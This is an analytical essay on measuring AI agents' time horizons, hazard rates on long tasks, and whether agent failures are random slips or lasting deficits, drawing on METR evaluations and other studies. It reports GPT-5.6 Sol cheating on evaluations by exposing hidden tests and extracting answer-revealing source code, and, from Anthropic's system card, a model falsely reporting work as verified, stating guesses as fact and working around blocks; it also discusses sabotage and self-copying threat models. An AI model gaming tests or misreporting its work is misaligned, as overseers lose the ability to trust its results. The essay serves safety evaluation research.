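In June 2026 METR (2026) ran the same suite on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the resulting estimate depended mostly on how METR scored cheating. METR counts a run as cheating if the agent exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

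METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for such runs, and several people review the candidates. METR then has to decide how to score the runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none reported |

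METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. A cheating run does not show whether the agent could have done the task honestly, so scoring it as a failure may understate the agent's ability, while scoring it as a success credits the agent with work it didn't do. Excluding the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

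METR usually counts doubtful runs as failures. This is sensible for comparing models, but it gives a low estimate of what a model can do, and an inability argument needs a cautious upper limit. An agent that can find the answer key in a system meant to hide it also has a skill that would be useful for sabotage, even if the task was designed to test something else.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The time horizon therefore contributed little to the judgement about risk for one of the strongest models of mid-2026. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, but METR says that the review changed none of its conclusions.

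### Outside reanalyses

Several people have reanalysed METR's published data. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested METR's assumption that a tenfold increase in the horizon reflects the same gain in ability everywhere on the scale. They used item-response theory, a family of methods for estimating the difficulty of test questions and the ability of test-takers, and let difficulty vary flexibly with the time a task takes humans. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

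Their estimates predicted results on unseen tasks better than the standard approach did on all 12 of their measures. The gain came mainly from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which are long out of date. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the reanalysis neither confirms nor refutes any current estimate. It does give a reason to be cautious about suites of longer tasks, because difficulty might level off or climb sharply again somewhere beyond 30 hours.

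Nguyen and Fithian also found that an agent's repeated runs on a task have the same result more often than METR's model implies. If each run were independent, with a chance of success set by the task's length, about 60% of the sets of runs would be all passes or all failures, but 83% were. Much of the uncertainty is therefore about which tasks an agent can do, and repeating a task does little to reduce it.

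The 80% horizons are less certain than the 50% ones. Barry's alternative curves lengthened them by up to 100% for recent models. Jonas Moss, in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), argued that the 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. Since competent reanalyses disagree even about whether these horizons are too short or too long, an 80% horizon is a weak basis for a claim about reliability.

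Nathan Witkin made a more basic objection in *Against the METR graph*, that the human completion times are unreliable. METR staff recruited the human testers for HCAST largely through their own professional networks, and the original study had only around three successful attempts per task. METR also paid the testers by the hour, which Witkin argued gave most of them a reason to go slowly despite the bonuses. METR calculated its confidence intervals as if these times were exact. Witkin expected that proper intervals for the human times would be enormous, and concluded that METR's graph "cannot be saved".

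In November 2026, a LessWrong author writing as ErnestScribbler tested part of this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Carrying the uncertainty in the human times through to the final estimates widened the intervals for the horizons by only 14%, so random error in those times is evidently a modest problem. Error in one direction would matter more. If the testers as a group were faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as individual testers differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. The estimated doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could also change the doubling time.

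The same reanalysis also included failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, partly because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. But when someone gives up after six hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer than six hours. Including the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, whereas most of Barry's changes lowered them.

### Newcomers and clean tasks

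Witkin's best evidence that the human times are too long came from METR's own paper. Kwa and colleagues found that, on a few real problems in METR's code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the METR staff who maintained it. If that ratio held generally, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to 40 minutes to 2.4 hours of work by someone who knows the project.

METR replies that the agent doesn't know the project either, so it is fair to compare it with a newcomer given the same instructions. On METR's own code, the agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times and worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted. This answers the charge of unfairness, but Witkin's practical point still holds, because a company deciding whether an agent can replace an experienced employee needs to know how long a maintainer would take.

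METR largely concedes that its tasks are unrealistically clean. They are self-contained, have clear goals and can be scored by a program, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR also reports that agents do worse on messier tasks. Kwa adds that the problem is hard to avoid when designing a benchmark, because AI companies train their models extensively on tasks that a program can grade. A benchmark made of such tasks will tend to overstate the models' abilities unless its tasks are more realistic than the companies' training material.

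### Applying a horizon to a harmful project

METR uses horizons when it assesses danger. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from November 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The result was on trend, and METR cited it in judging that the model added little risk of automated AI research or of an AI copying itself beyond human control. A rough estimate was enough because both threats involve work lasting far longer than even the top of the range.

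Using a horizon to estimate the chance that a particular harmful project would succeed is much harder. The horizon applies to software, machine-learning and security tasks, and Kwa reports that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. A project that needs both kinds of skill might fail because of the weaker one. Few of METR's tasks penalize a single mistake, and their surroundings rarely change unless the agent changes them, whereas an agent trying to survive on other people's computers would face defenders who react. None of the tasks involves interacting with a person.

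A model's chance of completing a particular task can be far from 50%, even if the task is as long as the model's 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 might complete a particular harmful 12-hour task nearly every time or never, and only a test that resembles the task could show which.

For longer projects, the predicted chance of success depends heavily on the curve used. Barry's figures imply that Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, which makes $b$ roughly 0.6. With that value, METR's formula predicts about a 17% chance of success on a project of one working month, or 167 hours. Under the constant failure rate that Ord proposed, the same 12-hour horizon gives a chance of less than 1 in 10,000. A developer could find the first number alarming but consider the second a comfortable safety margin, and the suite can't show which is more accurate because it has no task longer than 30 hours.

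## How does the chance of failure change as a run gets longer?

The 17% and the 1 in 10,000 differ so much because the two curves imply different hazard rates. The hazard rate is the chance that a run fails in its next stretch, given that it hasn't failed yet. In human mortality, the hazard rate is high in infancy, low in youth and rises again with age. For AI agents, researchers usually give the rate per minute of human time, and they measure the horizon in human time too.

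One formula, the Weibull curve, covers three simple shapes:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^{k}}$$

Here $S(t)$ is the chance of completing a task of length $t$, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $k$ determines how the hazard changes during the task. The hazard is constant if $k = 1$, falls if $k$ is below 1, and rises if $k$ is above 1. An agent with a one-hour horizon that has got through the first hour of a two-hour task has a 50% chance of getting through the second if $k = 1$, 70% if $k = 0.6$, and 28% if $k = 1.5$.

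### From a constant hazard to a falling one

Ord's 2025 half-life proposal sets $k$ to 1, so that $S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$ and the chance of success halves with each additional horizon length $h$. The hazard is then constant, so an agent that has worked for five hours without failing is as likely to fail in the next minute as it was in the first. Ord remarked that this would be a surprising property for a reasoning agent.

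Under the proposal, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. In METR's data, the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. A hazard that halved every seven months would also explain why METR found the 50% and 80% horizons doubling at almost the same rate.

A constant hazard fits the human testers less well. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant hazard predicts that they would complete about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the human curve may combine testers of different ability, since the success rate falls more slowly under a mix of constant hazards than under a single one.

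In February 2026, Ord abandoned the constant hazard rate for AI agents too, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis of METR's data had let $k$ vary and found it significantly below 1 for every model. Ord was convinced because every model departed from 1 in the same direction. The better fit alone would not have been enough, since an extra adjustable number always improves a fit. Most AI models, old and new, had a $k$ of about 0.6, and the newer ones improved by having a lower hazard throughout the task. People had a $k$ of about 0.37.

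A falling hazard weakens the inability argument, because an agent will succeed more often on tasks well beyond its horizon than the half-life model predicts. (On tasks shorter than the horizon, it will succeed less often than predicted.) The details are uncertain, though. Claude Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon, which is what a lower $k$ would produce. Its fitted $k$, however, was about the same as other models', which puzzled Ord, who suspected noise. METR's logistic curve, which also implies a falling hazard whenever its steepness $b$ is 1 or less, fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve.

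### Easy tasks among the survivors

The average hazard can fall even if no individual run gets safer. Suppose an agent starts 2,000 long tasks. Half are easy, with a constant 10% chance of failure per hour, and half are hard, with a constant 50% chance per hour.

| Hour | Easy tasks not yet failed | Hard tasks not yet failed | Share that fail during the hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 30% |
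| 2 | 900 | 500 | 24% |
| 3 | 810 | 250 | 19% |
| 4 | 729 | 125 | 16% |
| 8 | 478 | 8 | 11% |

The hazard in the last column falls because the hard tasks fail early and leave mostly easy ones, not because the agent becomes more reliable as it works. METR's data have the same problem, although METR sees each task at only one length. If every length has the same mix of easy and hard tasks, the agent will complete 70% of one-hour tasks, 53% of two-hour tasks and 36% of four-hour tasks, which looks like a falling hazard.

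Averaging across tasks can even hide a rising failure rate. If half the tasks are easy, with failure rates of 8%, 9% and 10% in the first three hours, and half are hard, with rates of 50%, 55% and 60%, then every run becomes more likely to fail as it goes on. But the average rate among the runs still going falls from 29% to 25% to 21%, because more of the hard runs have already failed.

Ord had pointed out this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao proved that constant hazards that differ between tasks can produce any METR-style logistic curve with a steepness of 1 or less. When Zhao simulated an agent with a constant hazard on tasks of varying difficulty, the fitted $k$ was 0.53, close to the 0.6 that led Ord to change his mind. The average hazard in METR's data does fall, but this is not evidence that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works.

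Pooling tasks has misled researchers about a related question, whether long runs tend to fail. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, analysed 9,374 runs in which 19 coding agents attempted the same 500 software bugs. Within one agent's record, the failed runs tend to be longer, as earlier studies had reported. Among different agents working on the same bug, the relationship reverses. Hard bugs take longer and defeat more agents, so the length of a run can look like a cause of failure when it is partly a sign of a difficult task. (The comparison on a single bug has its own weakness, since better agents may simply work for longer.)

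### Studies that find agents getting worse

Researchers can check every step to see what happens inside a run. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) gave nine models artificial tasks with up to 32 steps and analysed 10,664 runs. In each task, the model had to keep account balances, track a variable through a series of assignments, apply edits to a text, or follow a hidden chain by using a tool to inspect one link at a time.

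In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the pattern that fit best was success falling by a constant factor with each extra step, as it would if the hazard, or chance of failure at each step, were constant. In the long runs, however, mean step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of the run to 0.44 in the last third, which Mittal interpreted as a rising hazard.

That interpretation doesn't follow, because the average apparently includes runs that had already gone wrong, whereas a hazard rate is calculated only from runs that are still on track. Mittal found that agents rarely recovered after their first error, and if one wrong balance makes every later balance wrong, accuracy will fall during the run whether or not the hazard rate changes. Suppose the chance of a first error is 5% at every step and the agent never recovers. Over a 30-step run, average accuracy would fall from 76%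 in the first third to 27% in the last.

The chain task was the hardest. Seven of the nine models solved every two-step chain, but none solved more than a third of the 16-step chains. The results for individual models are noisy (Qwen2.5-7B solved 7% of four-step chains and 33% of 16-step ones). All nine models are also far behind the best of late 2026. Mittal also tested whether the growing amount of text caused the decline. Limiting how much of its history a model could see made success fall faster as steps were added, so the long history did not seem to be the cause.

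Mittal's forecasts also show why averages need care. The mean reliability per step was 0.61, which would give a success rate of only 2% over eight steps if it applied to every performer, but Mittal projected 42% over eight steps and 24% over 100. An average of separate forecasts for strong and weak performers could produce those higher figures, because the strong ones account for nearly all the success on long tasks.

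Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, argued that success declines faster than a constant hazard predicts. They gave 10 open models 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, with three attempts at each task in each of two scaffolds. In the simpler scaffold, the average success rates were:

| Human time | Average success | Constant-hazard prediction, using Khanal and colleagues' multiples |
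|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | starting point |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 58% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% | 34% |
| Over 2 hours | 52.1% | none given |

The prediction in the last column assumes that tasks in the second group are twice as long as those in the first, and that tasks in the third are four times as long. Some weaker models did worse than predicted. Mistral Nemo, for example, fell from 53.5% in the first group to 12.1% in the second, against a prediction of 28.6%. But the average model and DeepSeek V3, one of the strongest, did better than predicted. The multiples are too small if length means human time. A one-hour task is 20 times as long as a three-minute task, so a constant hazard would reduce 76.3% to less than 1%. These results don't establish a rising hazard, and the average would suggest a falling one if human time were the right measure.

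Human time may be the wrong measure of run length for some tasks. On a score that gives partial credit, software engineering results fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while document processing results barely changed, from 0.74 to 0.71. Khanal and colleagues note that a document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for a software task of the same length. An agent with a constant hazard per action would therefore seem to have quite different hazards per human minute in the two fields.

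Researchers also have to decide when a run failed. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used Claude to trace the errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original fault typically entered 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible after a median gap of 67% of the run. Whether a run counts as an early or late failure can therefore depend on whether researchers date it by the fault or by the symptom. The sample contained only failed runs, so it can't be used to estimate a hazard rate under either definition.

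A real rise in the hazard is still plausible. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes "self-conditioning", in which a model's earlier errors make further errors more likely, and estimates that 20% to 48% of failures on three agent benchmarks resemble it. An agent that could have recovered from one small mistake may be unable to recover from the series of mistakes that follows.

### What each kind of data can show

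Zhao's main contribution is working out which data could settle the question. A success curve with one result per task sets only a lower limit on the $k$ of a single run. If METR's logistic curve has a steepness of 0.6, the $k$ within each task could be 0.6, 1 or 3, and no amount of data of the same kind would show which.

Running each task twice can reveal $k$. In the example with easy and hard tasks, the agent completes 81% of easy two-hour tasks and 25% of hard ones. The chance that two runs of the same task both succeed is the average of $0.81^2$ and $0.25^2$, or 36%. That is also the agent's success rate on four-hour tasks, because with a constant hazard, completing a task twice is as hard as completing one task of twice the length. Completing it twice is easier than that if the hazard rises and harder if it falls. In general, succeeding twice at length $t$ is as likely as succeeding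 once at length $2^{1/k}\,t$.

Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no evidence of a falling hazard in any of the main analyses. For the strongest models, those with horizons of at least 100 minutes, the results mostly suggested a rising hazard. The estimated $k$ was clearly above 1 for all five such models in METR's older data and for nine of the ten in its newer data. But when Zhao used only the tasks in the newer data that people had timed, $k$ was not clearly above 1 for any of the ten. Runs that METR launched together might also share a fault, which would make their outcomes match too often and push $k$ upwards. When Zhao compared only runs from different batches, $k$ stayed clearly above 1 for all five models in the older data, but for only three of the five that could be checked in the newer data.

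Even a clear result would rest on the further assumption that the first two hours of a four-hour task are as hard as a two-hour task. Zhao tested the equivalent assumption with chains of arithmetic, in which each answer depends on the one before. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 chains of 24 steps and the same chains extended to 48 steps. It got the identical first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. For gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, the drop was 31.5 percentage points on the first 48 steps of a 96-step chain. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

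An agent may fail more often on long tasks because it gets worse as it goes on, or because a long task makes even the early steps it shares with shorter tasks harder. End-of-task results can't distinguish between these two problems. Khanal and colleagues may have observed the second. In their results, GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete the first subtask in 1% of its runs on the shortest tasks and 25% on the longest. They attributed this to errors that build on one another, but the longest tasks may have had harder first subtasks.

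Records of individual steps can separate these possibilities:

| Data | What they can show about the hazard |
|---|---|
| One result per task | The average across tasks, but not whether a single run gets safer or more dangerous |
| Repeated runs of each task | The direction within a run, if longer tasks don't make the same early steps harder |
| A checkpoint shared by short and long versions of a task | Whether longer tasks do make the same early steps harder |
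| Several checkpoints within each run | The direction within runs of that length, without comparing tasks of different lengths |

Zhao also had checkpoint records for the arithmetic chains. If the hazard is constant or falling, the chance of completing 48 steps can't be lower than the square of the chance of completing 24. In Zhao's first experiment it was about 50 percentage points lower than that square, so the hazard rose on at least some chains. This is the best evidence of a rising hazard in any of these studies, but it comes from small models doing arithmetic without tools. METR's pass-or-fail results don't allow the same check. Chen and colleagues list it as an open problem whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks.

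### A project ten times longer than the horizon

For an agent with a 16-hour horizon, a project ten times that long would take a person 160 hours, or about a month of full-time work. The table gives the agent's chance of completing such a project under each shape of hazard, now and after its horizon has doubled once and twice.

| Assumed curve | Horizon is a tenth of the project | After one doubling | After two doublings |
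|---|---|---|---|
| Falling hazard, METR's logistic curve with $b = 0.6$ | 20% | 28% | 37% |
| Falling hazard, Weibull curve with $k = 0.6$ | 6% | 16% | 30% |
| Constant hazard | 0.1% | 3% | 18% |
| Rising hazard, Weibull curve with $k = 1.5$ | 1 in 3 billion | 0.04% | 6% |

The value of 1.5 is only an illustration. The two falling curves differ by a factor of three at ten times the horizon, even though both fit METR's data about equally well, so a developer shouldn't put much weight on either figure. The uncertainty about very reliable performance on short tasks is even larger. A constant or rising hazard would give a developer a much larger safety margin today, but that margin would disappear quickly. Under a constant hazard, two doublings of the horizon make the project about 180 times more likely to succeed.

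An average can also be a poor guide to a particular project. In the example with easy and hard tasks, the agent has a 50% horizon of about 2.25 hours and an average chance of a little under 5% of completing a project ten times that long. That average combines a 9% chance on easy projects with a chance of about 1 in 6 million on hard ones.

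## Are failures random slips or lasting deficits in planning and recovery?

With 25 independent attempts at each project, the agent in the example of easy and hard projects would have a roughly 90% chance of completing an easy one at least once, but it would still fail at a hard one. Its failures on the easy projects look like slips, which are errors on steps it usually gets right. Its failures on the hard ones could come from a deficit, meaning it lacks an ability the project needs, such as choosing a workable plan or noticing that an earlier step went wrong.

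A developer who relies on weak autonomy as a safety margin needs to know whether the model's failures are random slips or lasting deficits. Repeating and checking the work can make up for slips without any change to the model, so anyone willing to pay for more computing could shrink the margin. Repetition and checking cannot supply an ability the model lacks, so a deficit lasts until a developer trains it away or a person compensates for it.

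### Running one task many times

The simplest test is to run an agent on the same task several times. Random slips would make it fail on some runs, while a lasting deficit would make it fail on all of them. The table compares METR's finding for GPT-5 on tasks close to its 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes with two extreme cases. In both cases, an agent attempts each task six times and also averages 50% success.

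| Results on one task | Every run has an even chance | The agent can do half the tasks and never the rest | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success every time | 1.6% of tasks | 50% | about a third |
| Mixed results | 96.9% | 0% | about a third |
| Failure every time | 1.6% | 50% | about a third |

GPT-5's results were far too consistent for random slips alone to explain its failures. Some tasks were mixed, meaning it passed them on some runs and failed them on others. If it averaged 50% on those, at least two-thirds of the variation in its results was between tasks, and at most a third was between runs of the same task. Still, the mixed tasks were a third of the total, which is a large share to depend on chance, and another attempt at them could well have succeeded.

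Six failures in a row are weak evidence of a lasting deficit. An agent that succeeds at a task 10% of the time has a 53% chance of failing all six runs. With 95% confidence, six failures rule out only success rates above about 39%. A developer who wants to show that a model cannot do something dangerous would need many more runs.

Random slips can also look like a lasting deficit if the task is long enough. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right but never repairs a mistake would almost certainly fail six out of six attempts at a 1,000-step task, even though it could do every step. To find out why an agent keeps failing, researchers have to test the individual steps as well as the whole task.

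### Carrying out a plan that is already known

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* describes an experiment that tests almost nothing except whether a model can carry out a series of steps. The researchers gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers chose the words and supplied the dictionary, so the model didn't need to plan or use outside knowledge.

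All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. It could clearly do the task, so these failures were slips. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones even when both were nearly perfect on the first step, which suggests size made them more reliable at a task they could already do.

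Those models had to answer immediately. Models did far better when they could write out their reasoning first. The researchers measured the most additions a model could complete in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even the very large DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one uncorrected error in 10,000 additions.

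The experiment also settled part of an older argument. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models failed when puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi became long enough, and took this as a sign that the models' reasoning was partly illusory. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* replies that the models must have known the correct plan, because they followed it for many moves before going wrong. In another reply, Khan and colleagues blamed the test's requirement that models write out every move without tools.

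Adding up numbers is much simpler than a real project because there is only one correct path and the model never has to choose what to do next. The researchers say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. A preliminary test also suggests that the errors weren't purely random. If they had been, letting several copies of a model vote on the answer should have noticeably increased the number of steps it could complete, but the gain was marginal.

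### Inconsistent errors

On ordinary benchmarks, researchers can ask whether a model makes the same mistake each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, did this for Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family. They collected at least 30 answers to most questions and split the error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

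Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their own average. The share of the error that comes from variance is the model's "error-incoherence". Three imaginary models answering a question with four options show what the measure picks up. (The figures use squared error, one of several versions that Hägele and colleagues tried.)

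| How the model answers | Share of error from variance | Result if many copies vote |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the same wrong option | 0% | Always wrong |
| Picks at random | 50% | Right a quarter of the time |
| Right 80% of the time, otherwise picks a wrong option at random | 87% | Almost always right |

On science questions, safety questions and real software bugs, this share rose as real models reasoned longer or took more actions. This is partly because harder questions take longer. But when Hägele and colleagues compared runs on the same question, the longer half was still clearly more inconsistent than the shorter half, though about equally accurate.

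This is weaker support for slips than it first appears, because a model that has no idea how to answer will also be inconsistent, as in the middle row of the table. An agent that can't diagnose a bug may try a different wrong fix each time, and voting among those fixes won't produce a right one. A run may also take longer because the model is already lost, in which case the length is a symptom of the inconsistency and not its cause.

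The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones inconsistency stayed level or rose, though the results were noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks on an artificial task, imitating a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Making the networks larger reduced bias faster than variance. The researchers took this to mean that the networks learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily over many steps.

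Hägele and colleagues concluded that future failures would more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. If so, inconsistency would protect people from a covert plan that takes months, but not from an agent that deletes the wrong database. However, they expect bias to dominate as a model improves if its developer accidentally trained it towards the wrong goal, and their tests deliberately used tasks with clear correct answers. The models they tested are also well behind those of late 2026.

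### Errors that cause more errors

Self-conditioning falls between a random slip and a lasting deficit. The first mistake may be chance, but the model is then worse at the task for the rest of the run. Starting a new run restores its ability.

To show that earlier mistakes themselves make a model less accurate later, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* inserts a chosen proportion of errors into the record of the model's earlier answers in the adding task and measures its accuracy at turn 100. A turn counts as correct if the model adds properly to the previous total, even if that total is wrong.

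When the record contained no errors, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100, so the length of the text was not much of a problem for them. Accuracy fell further as the researchers inserted more errors, and larger models were no more resistant. One possible explanation is that language models first learn by predicting how a text will continue, and a record full of mistakes is most likely to continue with another.

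Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not self-condition, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Removing the earlier turns also helped models that didn't reason, but telling them to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem. Self-conditioning is therefore not inevitable in long runs. It is less clear whether reasoning protects an agent in a real project, where the agent can't ignore its earlier work.

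### Mistakes that agents don't catch

The best evidence for a deficit in recovery comes from runs on more realistic tasks. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs in which agents fixed software bugs, worked in a computer terminal or analysed biological data. The agents used models from six families, including Claude, GPT and Gemini. Human annotators looked for the first step in each run that was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time and that took the task off course.

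After a first mistake, the agent failed to solve the task in 69.5% of runs, and in 38.5% it never noticed the mistake. When it did notice, an error message had usually alerted it. It caught the mistake unprompted in only about one run in seven. The first mistake was most often one of reasoning or planning. Invalid commands and pointless repetition were more common overall, but most of them followed from an earlier mistake.

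Rahman and colleagues probably oversimplify when they conclude that agents fail at long tasks because they rarely catch and reverse an early mistake, rather than because they make mistakes more often than on short tasks. In about 43% of the failed runs, the failure built up gradually, with no single turning point. In Zhao's arithmetic experiments, small models also made more mistakes on the same opening steps when the whole task was longer. Rahman and colleagues describe their findings on recovery as directional because the samples were smaller than in the rest of the study.

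They also found that mistakes came in clusters. In software tasks, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In terminal tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. This looks like self-conditioning, but a mixture of easy and hard runs could produce similar numbers. Suppose nine runs in ten have a 1% error rate at every step, the tenth has a 50% rate, and no step affects the next. A step would then be wrong 3.6% of the time after a correct step and 42.5% of the time after a wrong one. The adding experiment is better evidence that errors cause errors, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves.

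Even in software tasks, agents followed a wrong step with a right one about 60% of the time. An agent can therefore return to sensible-looking work without repairing the damage from its mistake. In 84.1% of the failed software and terminal runs, the last step looked correct on its own.

Whether an agent recovers depends heavily on what its surroundings tell it:

| Kind of task | Did the agent notice its mistake? | Tasks solved after a first mistake |
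|---|---|---|
| Software bugs | Its reasoning missed 76% of mistakes | 72% |
| Terminal work | Usually | 19% |

In software work, a failing test can expose a mistake that the agent overlooked, and a passing test confirms the repair. The terminal tasks gave less useful feedback, so agents often detected an error but couldn't fix it. Terminal runs made up almost three-quarters of the sample, which is why the overall recovery rate was so low. The pattern appeared in all four scaffolds that Rahman and colleagues examined in detail. Chen and colleagues similarly conclude in their survey that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it unless they have outside information.

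A harmful project may offer even less feedback than a terminal task. An agent that hides a flaw in its employer's code gets no error message when a reviewer becomes suspicious. An agent's record on software bugs could therefore overstate how well it would recover from mistakes in covert work. But a cyberattack often gives immediate feedback, because the agent can see whether a break-in worked.

Rahman and colleagues gave six strong models complete records of failed runs, and the models usually failed to identify the first mistake. The best result was 26.8% on software runs and 32.3% on terminal runs. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 7.2% on the software runs. The models often came close, and GPT-5.5 was within three steps of the right place in 48.7% of the software runs, but an agent has to know which step was wrong to undo it. This looks like a real deficit, though not necessarily a permanent one,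 because a model with only 4 billion parameters did better than all six after training on runs that people had labelled.

### Poor choices by stronger models

Most of these runs came from models that are no longer the strongest. METR's more recent tests of Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026, found two weaknesses. The model occasionally misread instructions, which seems like a random slip because it must have read most of them correctly. It also made poor choices on an open-ended research task, which seems more like a deficit in planning. However, METR's short summary doesn't mention repeated runs of that task, so those choices could also have been a random slip.

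Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 provides more evidence. The company sampled 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version by its own staff, and used Claude to look for problems that were unambiguous and seemed fixable, or that a competent employee would have avoided. The largest group it describes contained 41 cases in which the model stated an unverified guess as fact. In another 16, the model reported work as finished or verified when it wasn't, and in nine it worked around a block instead of stopping. Less obvious mistakes wouldn't be counted, so these figures are not overall error rates.

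In one case, an engineer asked the model to monitor a new software release. It searched for only one type of error and reported no errors, while 77,000 errors of another type accumulated. In another, it told a user that a rebuilt workflow was "verified end-to-end" after running only preliminary checks, and the workflow failed as soon as the user ran it.

In both cases, the model had the skill it needed but didn't use it. Searching for other errors was easy, and so was running the workflow. Anthropic also marks cases in which the model repeated a mistake even though the right lesson was already in its notes or the user had already given it. Such habits are more predictable than random slips, and running the task again may not help much if the agent skips the same check every time. But they are easier to deal with than a true lack of ability, because a person or a program can require the check.

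Anthropic found that when biologists worked with the model on long research projects, it tended to extend whatever approach they suggested instead of challenging it. It carried out plans even after detecting flaws in them, and it missed how errors would compound over many steps. Reviewers repeatedly made it revise or withdraw designs and timelines that were too optimistic. The same problems appeared in several kinds of exercise with different people, which makes them harder to dismiss as chance. This is the strongest sign of a lasting planning deficit in a leading model of 2026, and weak judgement in other kinds of research also suggests one.

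### What training has changed since 2025

Training has done most to reduce slips in carrying out a known plan. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) announced that the new models had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, writing it so that a computer can check every step. They had also helped engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Such work gives an agent constant, exact feedback, so these results don't show that the agent could find its own mistakes without that feedback. But a system that slipped as often as the models of early 2025 would have had great trouble finishing the work.

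Some deficits have also shrunk. Anthropic asked several models to predict which variants of a virus shell would assemble properly. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 did worse when given potentially misleading training data than when they relied on reasoning alone, which Anthropic had interpreted as poor judgement about which tools to use. Mythos 5 did about equally well with and without the data. Each model made eight attempts under each set of conditions, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the earlier models' trouble with the data. Further development evidently removed, or at least greatly reduced, a systematic error.

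False reports have also become much rarer, at least in tests. In a summary of the same system card, the company Digital Applied (2026) gives the rate of dishonest code summaries as 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4.6% for Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. False reports still occur in daily use, as the 16 in Anthropic's offices show.

Judgement has improved less clearly than execution. METR (2026) found that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. The finding of improvement rested mainly on one task, speeding up the training of a small language model, and on information from Anthropic.

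Some of the older long-run habits also remain. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for developers, covers turns that end before the work is done, coding agents that repeat existing code instead of merging it, and caution that builds up. The guide suggests prompts to address these problems, so Anthropic evidently expects better instructions to help. This suggests the problems are habits, since instructions couldn't do much for an ability the model lacked altogether.

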